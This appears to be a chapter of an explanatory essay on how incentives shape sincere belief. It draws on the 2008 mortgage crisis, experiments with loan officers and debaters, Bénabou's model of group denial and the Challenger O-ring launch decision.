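If the managers and executives were sincere, many well-informed people made the same mistake. The economists Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny offer an explanation in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (2012). Their model assumes that investors want safe assets and will pay for them, and that people fail to consider some unlikely outcomes at all when they think about the future. Financial firms then design securities that are safe in every outcome people do consider.

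In a simplified example with invented figures, a pool of mortgages will pay $100 million in normal times (a 90% chance), $90 million in a mild downturn (9%) and $50 million in a national crash (1%). A securitiser can promise investors only $50 million with complete safety, but one who forgets that a crash is possible will promise $90 million, of which $40 million looks safe but isn't.

The mistake barely changes the average value of the securities. Investors with a claim to $90 million will receive $89.6 million on average, because the crash is so unlikely. But they bought the claim for its safety. When bad news reminds them that a crash is possible, many will want to sell at once, and the few buyers willing to hold risky assets will demand a much lower price. Markets can therefore seize up before most of the losses occur. The rush to sell will be worse if firms have sold more of these securities,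 and they sell too many because the securities look safer than they are.

This psychological explanation also depends heavily on the situation. People overlook many kinds of unlikely events, but demand for safe assets makes one particular oversight profitable, so firms build products around it. An inventor in another field might unknowingly do something similar by improving a product in every respect that customers and regulators remember to check.

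In the model, investors must neglect the risk, but the firms that make the securities may or may not. If the firms see it, they are exploiting their customers. The home purchases suggest that many people in those firms shared the error, but don't establish that forgetting was the cause. Cheng and colleagues mention other possible causes, including collective denial, in which wishful thinking spreads among colleagues. They also cite the idea that issuers design nearly riskless debt so that nobody has a reason to investigate it. A security is easier to trade if buyers don't have to study the loans behind it, but then hardly anyone is checking when the loans get worse, so people could be honestly unaware of the risk because of how the security was designed.

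### Loan officers who rated the same loans differently

The securitisers' home purchases can show that their beliefs were sincere, but not where those beliefs came from. To find out whether pay can change how people judge risk, a researcher has to vary the pay while people assess the same loans. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2013) reports an experiment that did this with commercial bank loan officers. It measured which loans the officers approved and how risky they thought the loans were.

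When pay depended strongly on how well the loans performed, loan officers put more effort into checking applications and made more profitable decisions. The benefit was smaller if the pay was delayed or if the rules limited their losses on bad loans. Officers rated the same loans as significantly less risky under permissive pay than under pay for performance. Many of them were trained professionals with years of experience, so ignorance of the job is unlikely to explain the difference.

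The officers' personalities affected how they worked, but optimistic, overconfident and risk-averse officers did not respond to the pay schemes any differently from the rest, as a structural explanation predicts. A difference may have gone undetected, but the result gives little support to the idea that bad incentives corrupt only people who are already optimistic.

The ratings are weaker evidence of sincere belief than the home purchases, partly because an officer risks far less by recording a rating than a manager does by buying a second home. An officer who wants to approve a loan may record a low risk to justify the decision, without believing it. Or he may have checked the application less thoroughly and missed the warning signs, in which case the low rating would be honest but poorly informed. Cole and colleagues identify a cause but cannot be sure that the officers meant what they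 wrote, whereas Cheng and colleagues have good evidence that the managers were sincere but do not know what caused their beliefs.

In the experiment, Cole and colleagues also found that delaying the reward made loan officers respond to it less. This complicates a popular remedy. Bebchuk and colleagues recommend linking executives' rewards to long-term results and making them return bonuses if the profits prove illusory, which would remove the reason to accept the risky policy in the calculation above. But a bank that holds back pay until it sees how the loans perform may get less careful checking in the meantime, especially from junior staff who expect to have left by then.

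### Why sincere belief does not clear incentives of blame

Pay can help to produce an honest error. Discussion of the crisis often overlooks this and assumes that Wall Street either knew the danger and was greedy, or was honestly mistaken for reasons that had nothing to do with pay.

The loan officers' judgement of the same loans changed with their pay, which suggests that incentives can shape beliefs directly. Incentives can also preserve a mistaken belief by giving nobody a reason to test it. A lender that intends to sell a mortgage within weeks gains little from finding out that the borrower will default in three years. Its staff never have to check, so they can sincerely believe that the loan is sound.

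Hiring alone could also fill a firm with people who see little danger. Cheng and colleagues suggest that firms may prefer over-optimistic employees because they are cheaper to motivate. An employee who thinks the bank's shares are bound to rise will accept them in place of a larger salary.

Confidence in house prices and bonuses for lending can also reinforce each other. Suppose a lender makes a loan of $200,000 on a house worth $220,000, and the borrower soon defaults. If prices have risen by 10%, the house is worth $242,000 and the lender recovers the whole loan. If they have fallen by 30%, it is worth $154,000 and the lender loses $46,000, before the costs of a sale. People who were sure that prices could not fall nationally would therefore see careless lending as nearly harmless. They could earn bonuses for making more loans without feeling guilty, and the extra lending helped push prices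 higher, which seemed to confirm their belief.

The home purchases show that many of the managers were not selling securities while secretly expecting the whole housing market to collapse. The managers might still have been less confident in a job that rewarded doubt. To test that, a researcher would need to compare the homes bought by managers whose bonuses grew with the number of loans with those bought by similar managers on fixed salaries. The equity analysts are the closest comparison group, since they worked for similar firms but their income did not depend on mortgages. They bought second homes or costlier homes less often in 2005, but they also knew less about housing and had chosen a different career.

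## Debaters assigned a side: how incentives change beliefs

The mortgage managers chose their careers, so their optimism about house prices could have led them into the business or developed once they were in it. In competitive debating, the organisers assign each team a side at random shortly before it speaks. If the two sides then differ in what they believe, the assignment is the likely cause. Researchers can also pay debaters for stating their beliefs accurately, which reduces the doubt about sincerity that applied to the loan officers' ratings.

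### Fifteen minutes to prepare a case

For *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) ran field experiments at four international debating tournaments between 2019 and 2021. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued 19 motions, on topics from trade unions to geoengineering. Most were students, and they had on average more than two years of debating experience. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed them at the start of each tournament, then in every round after 15 minutes of preparation and after the hour-long debate.

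The surveys covered facts, confidence and attitudes. Debaters estimated how likely it was that a factual statement was true, where the statement would help one side if true. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area brought their country more disadvantages than advantages. Debaters also estimated the chance that teams supporting the motion would win at least half of the debates in other rooms. The question excluded their own debate so that confidence in their own skill would not affect the answer. Finally, they divided a sum of up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose work suited one side of the motion.

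On questions about facts and confidence, accurate answers improved a debater's chance of winning a prize of between €5 and €50. If *r* is the probability he states, and *R* is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, his chance of winning is 1 − (*R* − *r*)². If he thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true and says so, his chance is 76% on average. If he exaggerates and says 70%, it falls to 75%.

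Before debaters knew the motions, those later assigned to support them and those assigned to oppose them gave nearly identical answers about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two groups' answers differed.

| Measure | Gap just before the debate | Gap just after |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that suit the motion | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the case for the motion (online tournaments) | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
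| Donations to the charity that suits the motion | 0.10 of a step | 0.20 of a step |

Each gap is the supporters' average minus the opponents' average, and a step is the distance from one of the nine ways to split the donation to the next. Only the 0.10 gap could easily be due to chance. The factual gap before the debate was about a quarter of a standard deviation, wider than the 4.6-point gap associated with debaters' political leanings. But averaged over the three measures, the effect was about a fifth of what earlier laboratory experiments had found.

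After hearing the other side in the debate, debaters could list more arguments against their own position than before, but none of the three gaps between the two sides changed by more than chance could explain. At the online tournaments, debaters answered factual questions about all the motions again on the second day. About 80% of the gap measured after the debates remained, even though they had since argued at least one other motion. Schwardmann and colleagues could not contact the debaters after the tournaments, so it is not known whether the shift lasted a week.

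The size of the shift varied greatly between motions. The motion on whether states should fund geoengineering instead of trying to limit climate change had a shift more than twice the average for factual beliefs, while the shift was close to zero for the motion on whether poorer countries should invest in future technologies. The estimates for single motions are imprecise, and they provide no evidence that technology is a special case.

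### Did the debaters believe their answers?

Debaters might have exaggerated out of loyalty to their side, because small exaggerations barely reduced their expected winnings. Someone who thought a statement was 60% likely to be true but said 67% lowered their chance of winning by half a percentage point, worth about 25 cents when the prize was €50. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 did not clearly change the factual gap. The confidence gap fell from about 9 points to 5, but that could be due to chance. Earlier experiments on whether larger rewards for accuracy reduce convenient beliefs also had mixed results. These findings therefore do not rule out that some debaters exaggerated out of loyalty, or that much higher stakes would make people more accurate.

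Two other results suggest that the debaters' answers were mostly sincere. Of the arguments they listed, 57.0% favoured their own side before the debate and 54.5% did afterwards. Someone trying to defend his side to the researchers would be unlikely to make that concession. The effect also did not shrink when Schwardmann and colleagues excluded the 19% of debaters who had roughly guessed the study's purpose.

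Part of the shift came from one-sided preparation. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and then judged the case as if they had searched both sides equally. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this accounts for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. Ines could make the same mistake after a month of preparing an investor presentation, because she would have thought of many reasons the battery will sell and few reasons it might catch fire.

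Experience reduced the gap in factual beliefs but not the gap in confidence. The factual gap was about 10 points among less experienced debaters and 4 among more experienced ones. Debaters also know about the effect. At the online tournaments, the adjudicators, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted a factual gap of 10.5 points, and the actual gap was 7.8.

### Confidence before an interview

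The debaters became more certain of a case they were assigned. Founders also have to sell themselves. In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Schwardmann and van der Weele tested whether expecting to do so changes what people think of their own ability. They gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and put them in anonymous groups of four. Half of the participants then learned that they could earn €15 if they convinced interviewers that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, and could win €3 for an accurate answer.

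Since two people in every four are in the top two, accurate estimates should average 50%. People who expected no interview averaged 57.8%, and people who expected one averaged 62.0%. Leaving out one unusually modest participant makes the difference statistically insignificant. But when Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated the experiment with 400 other people, they found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

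As a rough estimate from these figures, the prospect of an interview accounts for about a third of the 12 points by which the interviewees overrated their chances in the first experiment, and about three-fifths of the 11 points in the second. The remaining overestimation was present without that incentive.

To find out whether confidence makes people more persuasive, Schwardmann and van der Weele had to vary it independently of ability. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a coloured ball whose colour correctly indicated, three times out of four, whether they were in the top two. Luck therefore made some contestants more confident than others of equal ability.

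In the interviews, contestants said only one sentence, about how likely they were to be in the top two. Interviewers, who were paid for judging correctly, rated contestants who had seen the encouraging ball about 6 points higher than equally successful contestants who had not. Each extra point of private confidence raised the rating by about 0.3 points. Roughly half of this increase came from the number the contestant stated and half from how he came across.

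Confidence did make people more persuasive, but the ball affected their confidence much more than the prospect of an interview did. Each point of confidence raised a person's rating by 0.3 points, so the 4 points of confidence that people gained by expecting an interview would raise their rating by little more than 1 point. Interviewers who had first taken a three-minute lesson in spotting lies did not seem to respond to confidence at all, but very few contestants in that part of the experiment saw a misleading ball, so the result is hard to interpret.

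Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in a written task. People who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their performance, and when they could look for information about how well they had done, they searched in a way that tended to bring them good news. The extra confidence made them more persuasive. The debating tournaments offer only weak support for such a benefit. Debaters whose earlier beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

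### Why denial can spread through a group

People can also form convenient beliefs when they have no one to persuade, because hope feels better than dread. Brunnermeier and Parker's account, described earlier, concerns one person at a time. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, examines what happens when people depend on one another's decisions.

In his model, everyone working on a joint project receives the same news about its prospects. When the news is bad, each person either faces it or denies it, for example by explaining it away or not thinking about it. People who face it stop putting effort into the project, while those who deny it carry on. As they wait for the outcome, they feel hope or dread in proportion to what they expect. Each person's share of the outcome depends on the others' actions as well as their own.

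Suppose Ines and her partner, Omar, get a test report suggesting that their new battery does not work. If the battery worked, Ines would eventually gain 10 points. Her hope or dread about an outcome counts half as much as the outcome itself, so denying the report gives her 5 points of comfort now. But if she carries on with a faulty battery, she loses 6 points, 4 from wasted work and 2 from later losses.

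If Omar faces the report, Ines does better by facing it too. She gets 0 points, whereas denial would give her 5 − 6 = −1.

Now suppose Omar denies the report and carries on, running up debts that will lose Ines 8 points whatever she believes. If she faces the report, she loses another 4 points from dreading those debts, for a total of −12. If she denies it, she loses 8 points through Omar and 6 through her own mistake but gains 5 in comfort, for a total of −9, so she is better off denying it.

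Omar's persistence could also help her. Perhaps the battery has a modest use even if it disappoints, and his extra work brings her 2 points. If she accepts the report, she gets those 2 points plus 1 point of pleasure from expecting them, for a total of 3. If she denies it, she gets 2 − 6 + 5 = 1.

| What Omar does | Ines faces the report | Ines denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Faces it | 0 | −1 |
| Denies it, which harms her | −12 | −9 |
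| Denies it, which helps her | 3 | 1 |

When denial harms the other partner, two identical partners can end up either both facing the report or both denying it. In either case neither wants to switch alone, although both would be 9 points better off facing it together than denying it together. When denial helps the other partner, it does not spread, because a realist has less to dread. One partner's denial can even lead the other to face the report. If a sound battery were worth 13 points to Ines, her comfort would be 6.5, and she would deny the report if Omar faced it but face it if he denied it.

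The calculations assume that Ines forgets she dismissed the report. Bénabou also considers people who know they tend to dismiss bad news. If the news is good four times in five and Ines always dismisses bad news, she can be only 80% sure that good news she remembers was real. When both partners deny the report, this doubt reduces her comfort from 5 points to 3, but denial is still ahead by 1 point. However, she now has the same doubt when the news really is good, which is why, in the model, denial that harms other members always leaves the group worse off on average, even after counting the comfort.

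In Bénabou's model, denial spreads because other people's mistakes make the truth harder to bear. Everyone sees the same report, so nobody copies colleagues on the chance that they know more. The effect is strongest when members cannot easily leave and their fortunes depend heavily on each other. If the project's leader can harm the staff more than they can harm him, they tend to adopt his attitude, while theirs has little effect on him. Bénabou expects the greatest danger in ventures that use new and complex technologies and are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster.

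He argues that such groups should protect dissent before bad news arrives. Once people have begun to deny bad news, they may all prefer to silence whoever repeats it. If they know from the start that a whistleblower will be hard to ignore, they have less to gain from denial.

Optimism can also be good for a group. *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork* (Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment that used easy and hard quizzes to make people more or less confident in their ability. Overconfident people worked harder and left less work to their teammates, and their teams earned more. This resembles the case in which Omar's persistence helps Ines, but it does not show that the same confidence would help when the product is dangerous.

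The same sums show how limited liability could change beliefs. If Ines is spared the 2 points of later losses, she loses only 4 points by carrying on with a faulty battery. Denial then leaves her 1 point better off, even when Omar faces the report. Harm to the neighbours would change the sums only if Ines cared about the neighbours or had to pay for the harm.

The evidence for the model is mostly indirect. Bénabou acknowledged in 2013 that nobody had yet formally studied motivated reasoning at the level of a whole firm or market. He cites experiments in which people who learned their rank on an intelligence test adjusted their beliefs less after bad news than after good. This did not happen when the rank was random. He also notes that employees of Bear Stearns still held 30% of its shares on its last day. That suggests their confidence was sincere, but ordinary optimism or a tendency for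 doubters to leave the firm would also produce such confidence.

### Failed replications

A well-known experiment on convenient beliefs has failed to replicate. Di Tella and colleagues (2015) found that people who could take more of a stranger's money were more likely to believe that the stranger was corrupt. *Upset but (almost) correct* (Verrina, 2025) repeated the experiment with some changes and a larger sample, and did not find the effect. If anything, beliefs moved slightly in the opposite direction. This weakens the general claim that people believe whatever suits them. It does not directly contradict the debating results, because the experiment concerned excuses for selfishness, whereas the debaters were preparing to persuade.

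A much larger project tested an older idea, that people change their minds to make sense of something they have freely chosen to do. Students in 39 laboratories wrote either an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, which they opposed, or a neutral one. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, those who argued for higher fees were more likely to change their attitude. But students who had a choice changed no more than students who were told what to write. This counts against the older idea, although it fits the debating study, in which people's views changed even though they had not chosen their side.

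Whether people learn their role before or after seeing the evidence may also matter. In 1995 Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on an imaginary lawsuit. Pairs who learned their sides before reading it disagreed more about a fair settlement than pairs who learned them afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues report that an exact replication in 2019 found an effect about half as large.

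### From a debating hall to an engineering firm

The effect of a role could be weaker or stronger in engineers than in debaters. The debaters had 15 minutes, could not look anything up and lost almost nothing by being wrong. The effect could be weaker in an engineer because she can test a battery, and a fire is hard to explain away. It could be stronger because she may spend years in the job, her pay and reputation may depend on the product, and she chose the work, probably because she already believed in it.

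Feedback can correct inflated beliefs if people can't avoid it. The contestants in Munich changed their estimates substantially after seeing the ball, even though they knew it might be misleading. But outside a laboratory, people often choose which feedback to seek and remember. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research in which managers misremembered their past performance reviews in ways that kept them overconfident. Bénabou cites a study of fund managers who traded more boldly after a good year but not more cautiously after a bad one. People may get no feedback about a rare disaster until it happens.

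Some evidence from outside the laboratory fits the debating results. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research showing that financial advisers invest their own money in the same poorly performing funds that they earn commissions for selling, which suggests that they believe their own advice. Schwardmann and colleagues also suggest that founders pitching to investors may become overconfident in the same way, and mention Theranos, though they acknowledge that this is speculation.

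If they are right, Ines could be sincere enough about her batteries' safety to keep one beside her children's bedroom, and still believe they are safe because of her investors. The random draw that assigned the debaters their sides acted through their psychology to determine which facts they found more plausible. The same people would have given different answers if they had drawn the other side.

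The debates cannot show how much of any particular founder's optimism arises this way. The Munich participants who expected no interview also overrated themselves, and investors may choose founders who were already optimistic. Separating these causes would require knowing what Ines thought of the fire risk before she had anything to sell.

Sincere beliefs that are shaped by a person's role also need a different remedy. Warning Ines about bias might achieve little, since the debaters' beliefs shifted even though their community expects this bias. A better safeguard would be to have engineers who never present the battery to investors assess its fire tests, and to record their judgement before anyone sets a launch date. Those engineers would still need protection from the people who do present it, because their assessment won't help if Ines can ignore it.

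## The Challenger launch: risk accepted step by step

Engineers can judge a product unsafe and still be overruled by the people who have to sell it. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA against launching Challenger in freezing weather the next morning. Thiokol's managers reversed the advice before midnight. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

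The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, traced the disaster to a failed seal in the right booster. NASA and Thiokol had known for years that hot gas was damaging these seals. Writers on the accident still disagree about whether the managers knowingly took a risk or had come to believe the damage was harmless.

### A joint that opened under pressure

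Crews joined the sections of each booster at the launch site. At each of these field joints, the rim of one steel section fitted into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings, a quarter of an inch thick and about 37 feet around, sealed the gap, and putty kept the burning gas away from them. The second ring was a backup.

In a 1977 test, engineers filled a booster case with water at high pressure, and the metal parts of the joint bent away from each other. Thiokol's designers had expected the pressure at ignition to close the joint more tightly. Because the joint opened, the rubber rings had to spring outwards in a fraction of a second to keep the gap sealed, which cold rubber does slowly. When Thiokol tested the rings in 1985, they kept contact with the metal at 100°F and lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F they had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped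 the test.

According to the Rogers Commission, NASA chose Thiokol in 1973 mainly because it was the cheapest of four bidders, although evaluators had ranked it last for design and development. In 1978 and 1979, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote memos objecting to the joint. In the second, they called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". Thiokol apparently never received the memos, and the Commission found no reply from the Marshall manager who received them.

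### How each flight justified the next

The shuttle first flew in April 1981. On its second flight, gas damaged a seal. Before every launch, NASA held a series of flight readiness reviews, where managers had to justify accepting any known problem.

| When | What engineers learned | Why flights continued |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring, which nobody had expected it to reach | Nobody raised the damage at the next flight's reviews |
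| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened | NASA waived its rule requiring a backup and relied on the main ring |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged the main rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), gas got past main rings and heated a backup ring | Managers cited the 1984 review and the backup ring |
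| June 1985 | At the joint with the booster's nozzle, gas had removed 0.171 inches of a main ring and begun to damage the backup | Engineers blamed a weak leak test and strengthened it |

In 1982 NASA accepted an unreliable backup ring because it trusted the main ring, and in 1985 it accepted damage to the main ring partly because there was a backup. Each decision sounded reasonable in its own review, but taken together they meant that nobody had good grounds to trust either ring.

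The damage found in June 1985 was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the maximum applied only to a ring that had sealed, and this ring never had. He imposed a launch constraint, which barred any launch until someone had resolved the problem or justified flying with it. He waived the constraint for each of the next six flights and for Challenger's. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked him why he still trusted the calculation for the field joints after it had failed for the nozzle.

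The leak test, which forced air through the joint to check the rings, blew holes in the putty that later let jets of hot gas through. As Thiokol raised the test pressure in the nozzle joint from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew that the test caused holes, but accepted them because a lower-pressure test could miss a ring that did not seal at all.

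Managers came to describe the undamaged part of the ring as a safety margin. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared this to finding a crack one-third of the way through a beam in a new bridge and claiming a safety factor of three. Engineers had designed the rings to suffer no damage, so any damage meant that they did not understand the joint.

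Feynman found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines, which were separate from the boosters. NASA's original rule let an engine fly for only half as long as two sample engines had run without failing. After turbine blades began to crack, NASA limited the blades to 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which inspectors had first found a crack. It then argued that a cracked blade counted as a failure only if it broke.

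### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time, far colder than at any previous launch. In a teleconference with NASA the evening before, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly argued that cold, hardened rings would seal too slowly. After the January 1985 launch, he had seen grease blackened by hot gas between the rings. NASA officials asked him to quantify the danger, and he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that gas had also passed a main ring on a launch at 75°F.

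Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the rings reached 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy also objected, and later admitted he might have said something about having to wait until April. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty.

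Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson repeated their objections until, Boisjoly said, it was clear that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision, and Thiokol recommended to NASA that it launch. By the Commission's figures, the joint was at 31°F (about −1°C) when Challenger took off.

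Records of past flights contained better evidence about temperature than anyone presented that night. The managers compared only the flights with damaged seals, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F without an obvious pattern. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found field-joint damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because all four cold flights came after Thiokol had strengthened the leak test. Among the 15 flights with the stronger test, the chance is about 1 in 90. This was still a good reason to wait, and the engineers could have worked it out from records they already had.

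### The case that managers knowingly gambled

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its advice at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". The timing supports this, because the same people gave opposite advice within an hour while the flight records stayed the same. Mason said that the managers had meanwhile grasped the importance of tests in which rings sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of them, but those tests did not address how slowly a cold ring moves.

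NASA was also trying to fly more often, and went from four shuttle launches in 1983 to nine in 1985. Boisjoly warned his managers in July 1985 that Thiokol might lose the booster contract to a competitor if it did not fix the seals. Two NASA officials said NASA waived the backup rule in 1983 so that the next shuttle could fly, although the man who signed the waiver denied any connection between the two.

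According to *Power to Explore*, Marshall's official history, the Commission found that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. By this account, managers either knew of the risk and accepted it or, on the lesser charge, failed to see it.

Lund's testimony fits the lesser charge better. He said that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that the booster would fail, and he did not notice the reversal until days later. Nobody could have met that standard. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that five of Challenger's six field joints held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Lund had a reason to present himself as confused rather than reckless, but Boisjoly, who had opposed the launch, also said the burden of proof had been reversed.

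The launch would also have been a strange gamble to take deliberately, since Thiokol had suggested in the first call that evening waiting only until noon or the afternoon. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told Mulloy that he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. Managers who carried on after hearing this were risking their careers, so by the own-stake test they probably thought a disaster unlikely. But they risked only their careers, whereas the founder of the Titan submersible travelled in his own vessel. The astronauts risked their lives, but John Young, the head of their office, later called the joint "the secret seal" because nobody he knew had heard of the problem.

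### Vaughan's case for an honest mistake

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the rules, and that following them led to the disaster. She had begun her research expecting to find that they had broken rules under pressure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies accident research to artificial intelligence, calls her study a landmark.

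The best-known part of her explanation is the normalization of deviance. When a result was unexpected, the people involved held a formal review and found a reason to accept it, and a safe flight then seemed to confirm that reason. They judged the next result against what they had already accepted rather than the original design. Because they saw the warning signs one at a time, often mixed with reassuring ones, no single flight seemed to require them to stop.

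Some of the most worried engineers reasoned this way too. Boisjoly told the Commission that laboratory tests had made him comfortable with flying in normal temperatures. Brian Russell, who was on Thiokol's team for fixing the seals, wrote in December 1985 at Marshall's request to ask for the problem to be closed on NASA's tracking list. But Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began one progress report with the word "HELP!" and told the team that the company should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the joint.

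Vaughan also describes a culture of production, in which people took tight budgets and schedules for granted and saw waivers as ordinary paperwork. Boisjoly broke no rule by speaking up, but engineers in this culture expected arguments to come with numbers, so his photographs of blackened grease counted for little.

The last part, structural secrecy, means that the way an organisation divides information keeps people from seeing the whole pattern, even if nobody intends to hide it. In February 1985, Thiokol and Marshall prepared 18 pages on the seals, including a warning about cold. By the time the analysis reached NASA's top review, it was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. The officials at the top of the launch process did not know about the launch constraint or Mulloy's waivers. Five days before the launch, staff at Marshall marked the seal problem as closed, so it did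 not come up as an open constraint in Challenger's review. Mulloy said the closure was a mistake. The Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the teleconference.

Some of this silence looks less accidental. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, to tell him that bad weather might keep ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the argument about the seals that had just ended. He later said that Marshall had resolved it at its own level and that no rule required him to pass it on. Aldrich testified that critical problems were supposed to reach him. In the Commission's view, Marshall tended to handle serious problems internally instead of reporting them. But in August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall had briefed headquarters on every case of seal damage, and the Commission thought this should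 have been enough to stop flights until the joint was fixed.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan attributes to culture what she should attribute to power. He argued that managers who wanted to launch overruled engineers who objected, and that calling this a shared culture makes the decision look more collective than it was. Vaughan replies that her account already includes pressure from politicians and NASA's leaders, who set the budgets and schedules that shaped what people below them regarded as normal. Managers could therefore favour production without consciously trading lives for it. She adds that explaining a mistake does not excuse it, and she assigns much of the responsibility to those leaders.

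Vaughan's account explains the years before the teleconference better than the teleconference itself. Through 1985, nobody had to overrule the engineers to keep the shuttle flying with damaged seals, because many of them agreed to it. At the teleconference, however, the engineers recognised that this launch departed from what they had accepted, and said so. Habit may explain why Marshall's managers found the warning unconvincing, but Thiokol's managers had already accepted it and changed their advice only after an important customer objected.

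### A thousandfold disagreement about the odds

Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight as high as about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A NASA range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that success had to be close to certain because the shuttle carried people, but the need for a safe shuttle was not evidence that it was safe.

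In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a pattern he called the certainty trough. People who produce knowledge about a technology know its weak points and are moderately uncertain. People who rely on that knowledge without producing it, such as programme managers, are the most confident. Outsiders and supporters of rival technologies are the least confident. Feynman's figures for failure of the shuttle's main engines allow a rough test of this pattern.

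| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure per flight |
|---|---|
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

MacKenzie's account fits management and the outside adviser. It fits the two groups of engineers less well, because Rocketdyne's were closest to the work and yet much more optimistic than Marshall's. Rocketdyne also sold the engines, so commercial interest may have offset what its engineers knew about the engines' faults. The estimates are a loose test of the account, because the size of an estimate doesn't show how certain someone was, and an engineer could be quite sure that the risk was as high as 1 in 100.

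In an article for Caltech's magazine, Feynman (1987) described asking three engineers and one manager at Marshall to write down the chance of an engine failure. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager, Judson Lovingood, eventually said 1 in 100,000, although he had trained as an engineer and the accident had already happened. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but Lovingood's case suggests that such estimates are a poor guide to how someone will act. The evening before the launch, he had advised his superior that NASA should not launch if Thiokol held to its objection.

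Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure but did not choose between them. The figure may have been a strategic misrepresentation to reassure the government that paid for the shuttle, or NASA's managers may have believed it because they communicated so poorly with their engineers.

### What a safe flight teaches

The 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident could do little to settle the disagreement. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes was about 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely should therefore have raised the probability of the lower one only from 50% to about 56%. The damaged seals were more informative, because a system with a 1 in 100,000 risk should rarely come close to failing.

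People seem to treat such near misses as signs of safety rather than as warnings. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people, including NASA staff, to evaluate the manager of an unmanned space mission. Participants rated him about as highly when luck alone had saved the mission as when it had gone smoothly. In a related task, people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not.

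In *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks*, William Starbuck and Frances Milliken (1988) made a similar argument about whole organisations. They argued that repeated success makes safety margins look wasteful, so managers trim them to save time or money, and each success after a cut encourages another. This explanation is psychological, because it depends on success making people overconfident, but budgets and schedules determine what they do with that confidence. It fits the shuttle's engine rules particularly well. It fits the O-rings a little less closely, because NASA kept flying after discovering that their margin was smaller than planned, rather than deliberately trimming it.

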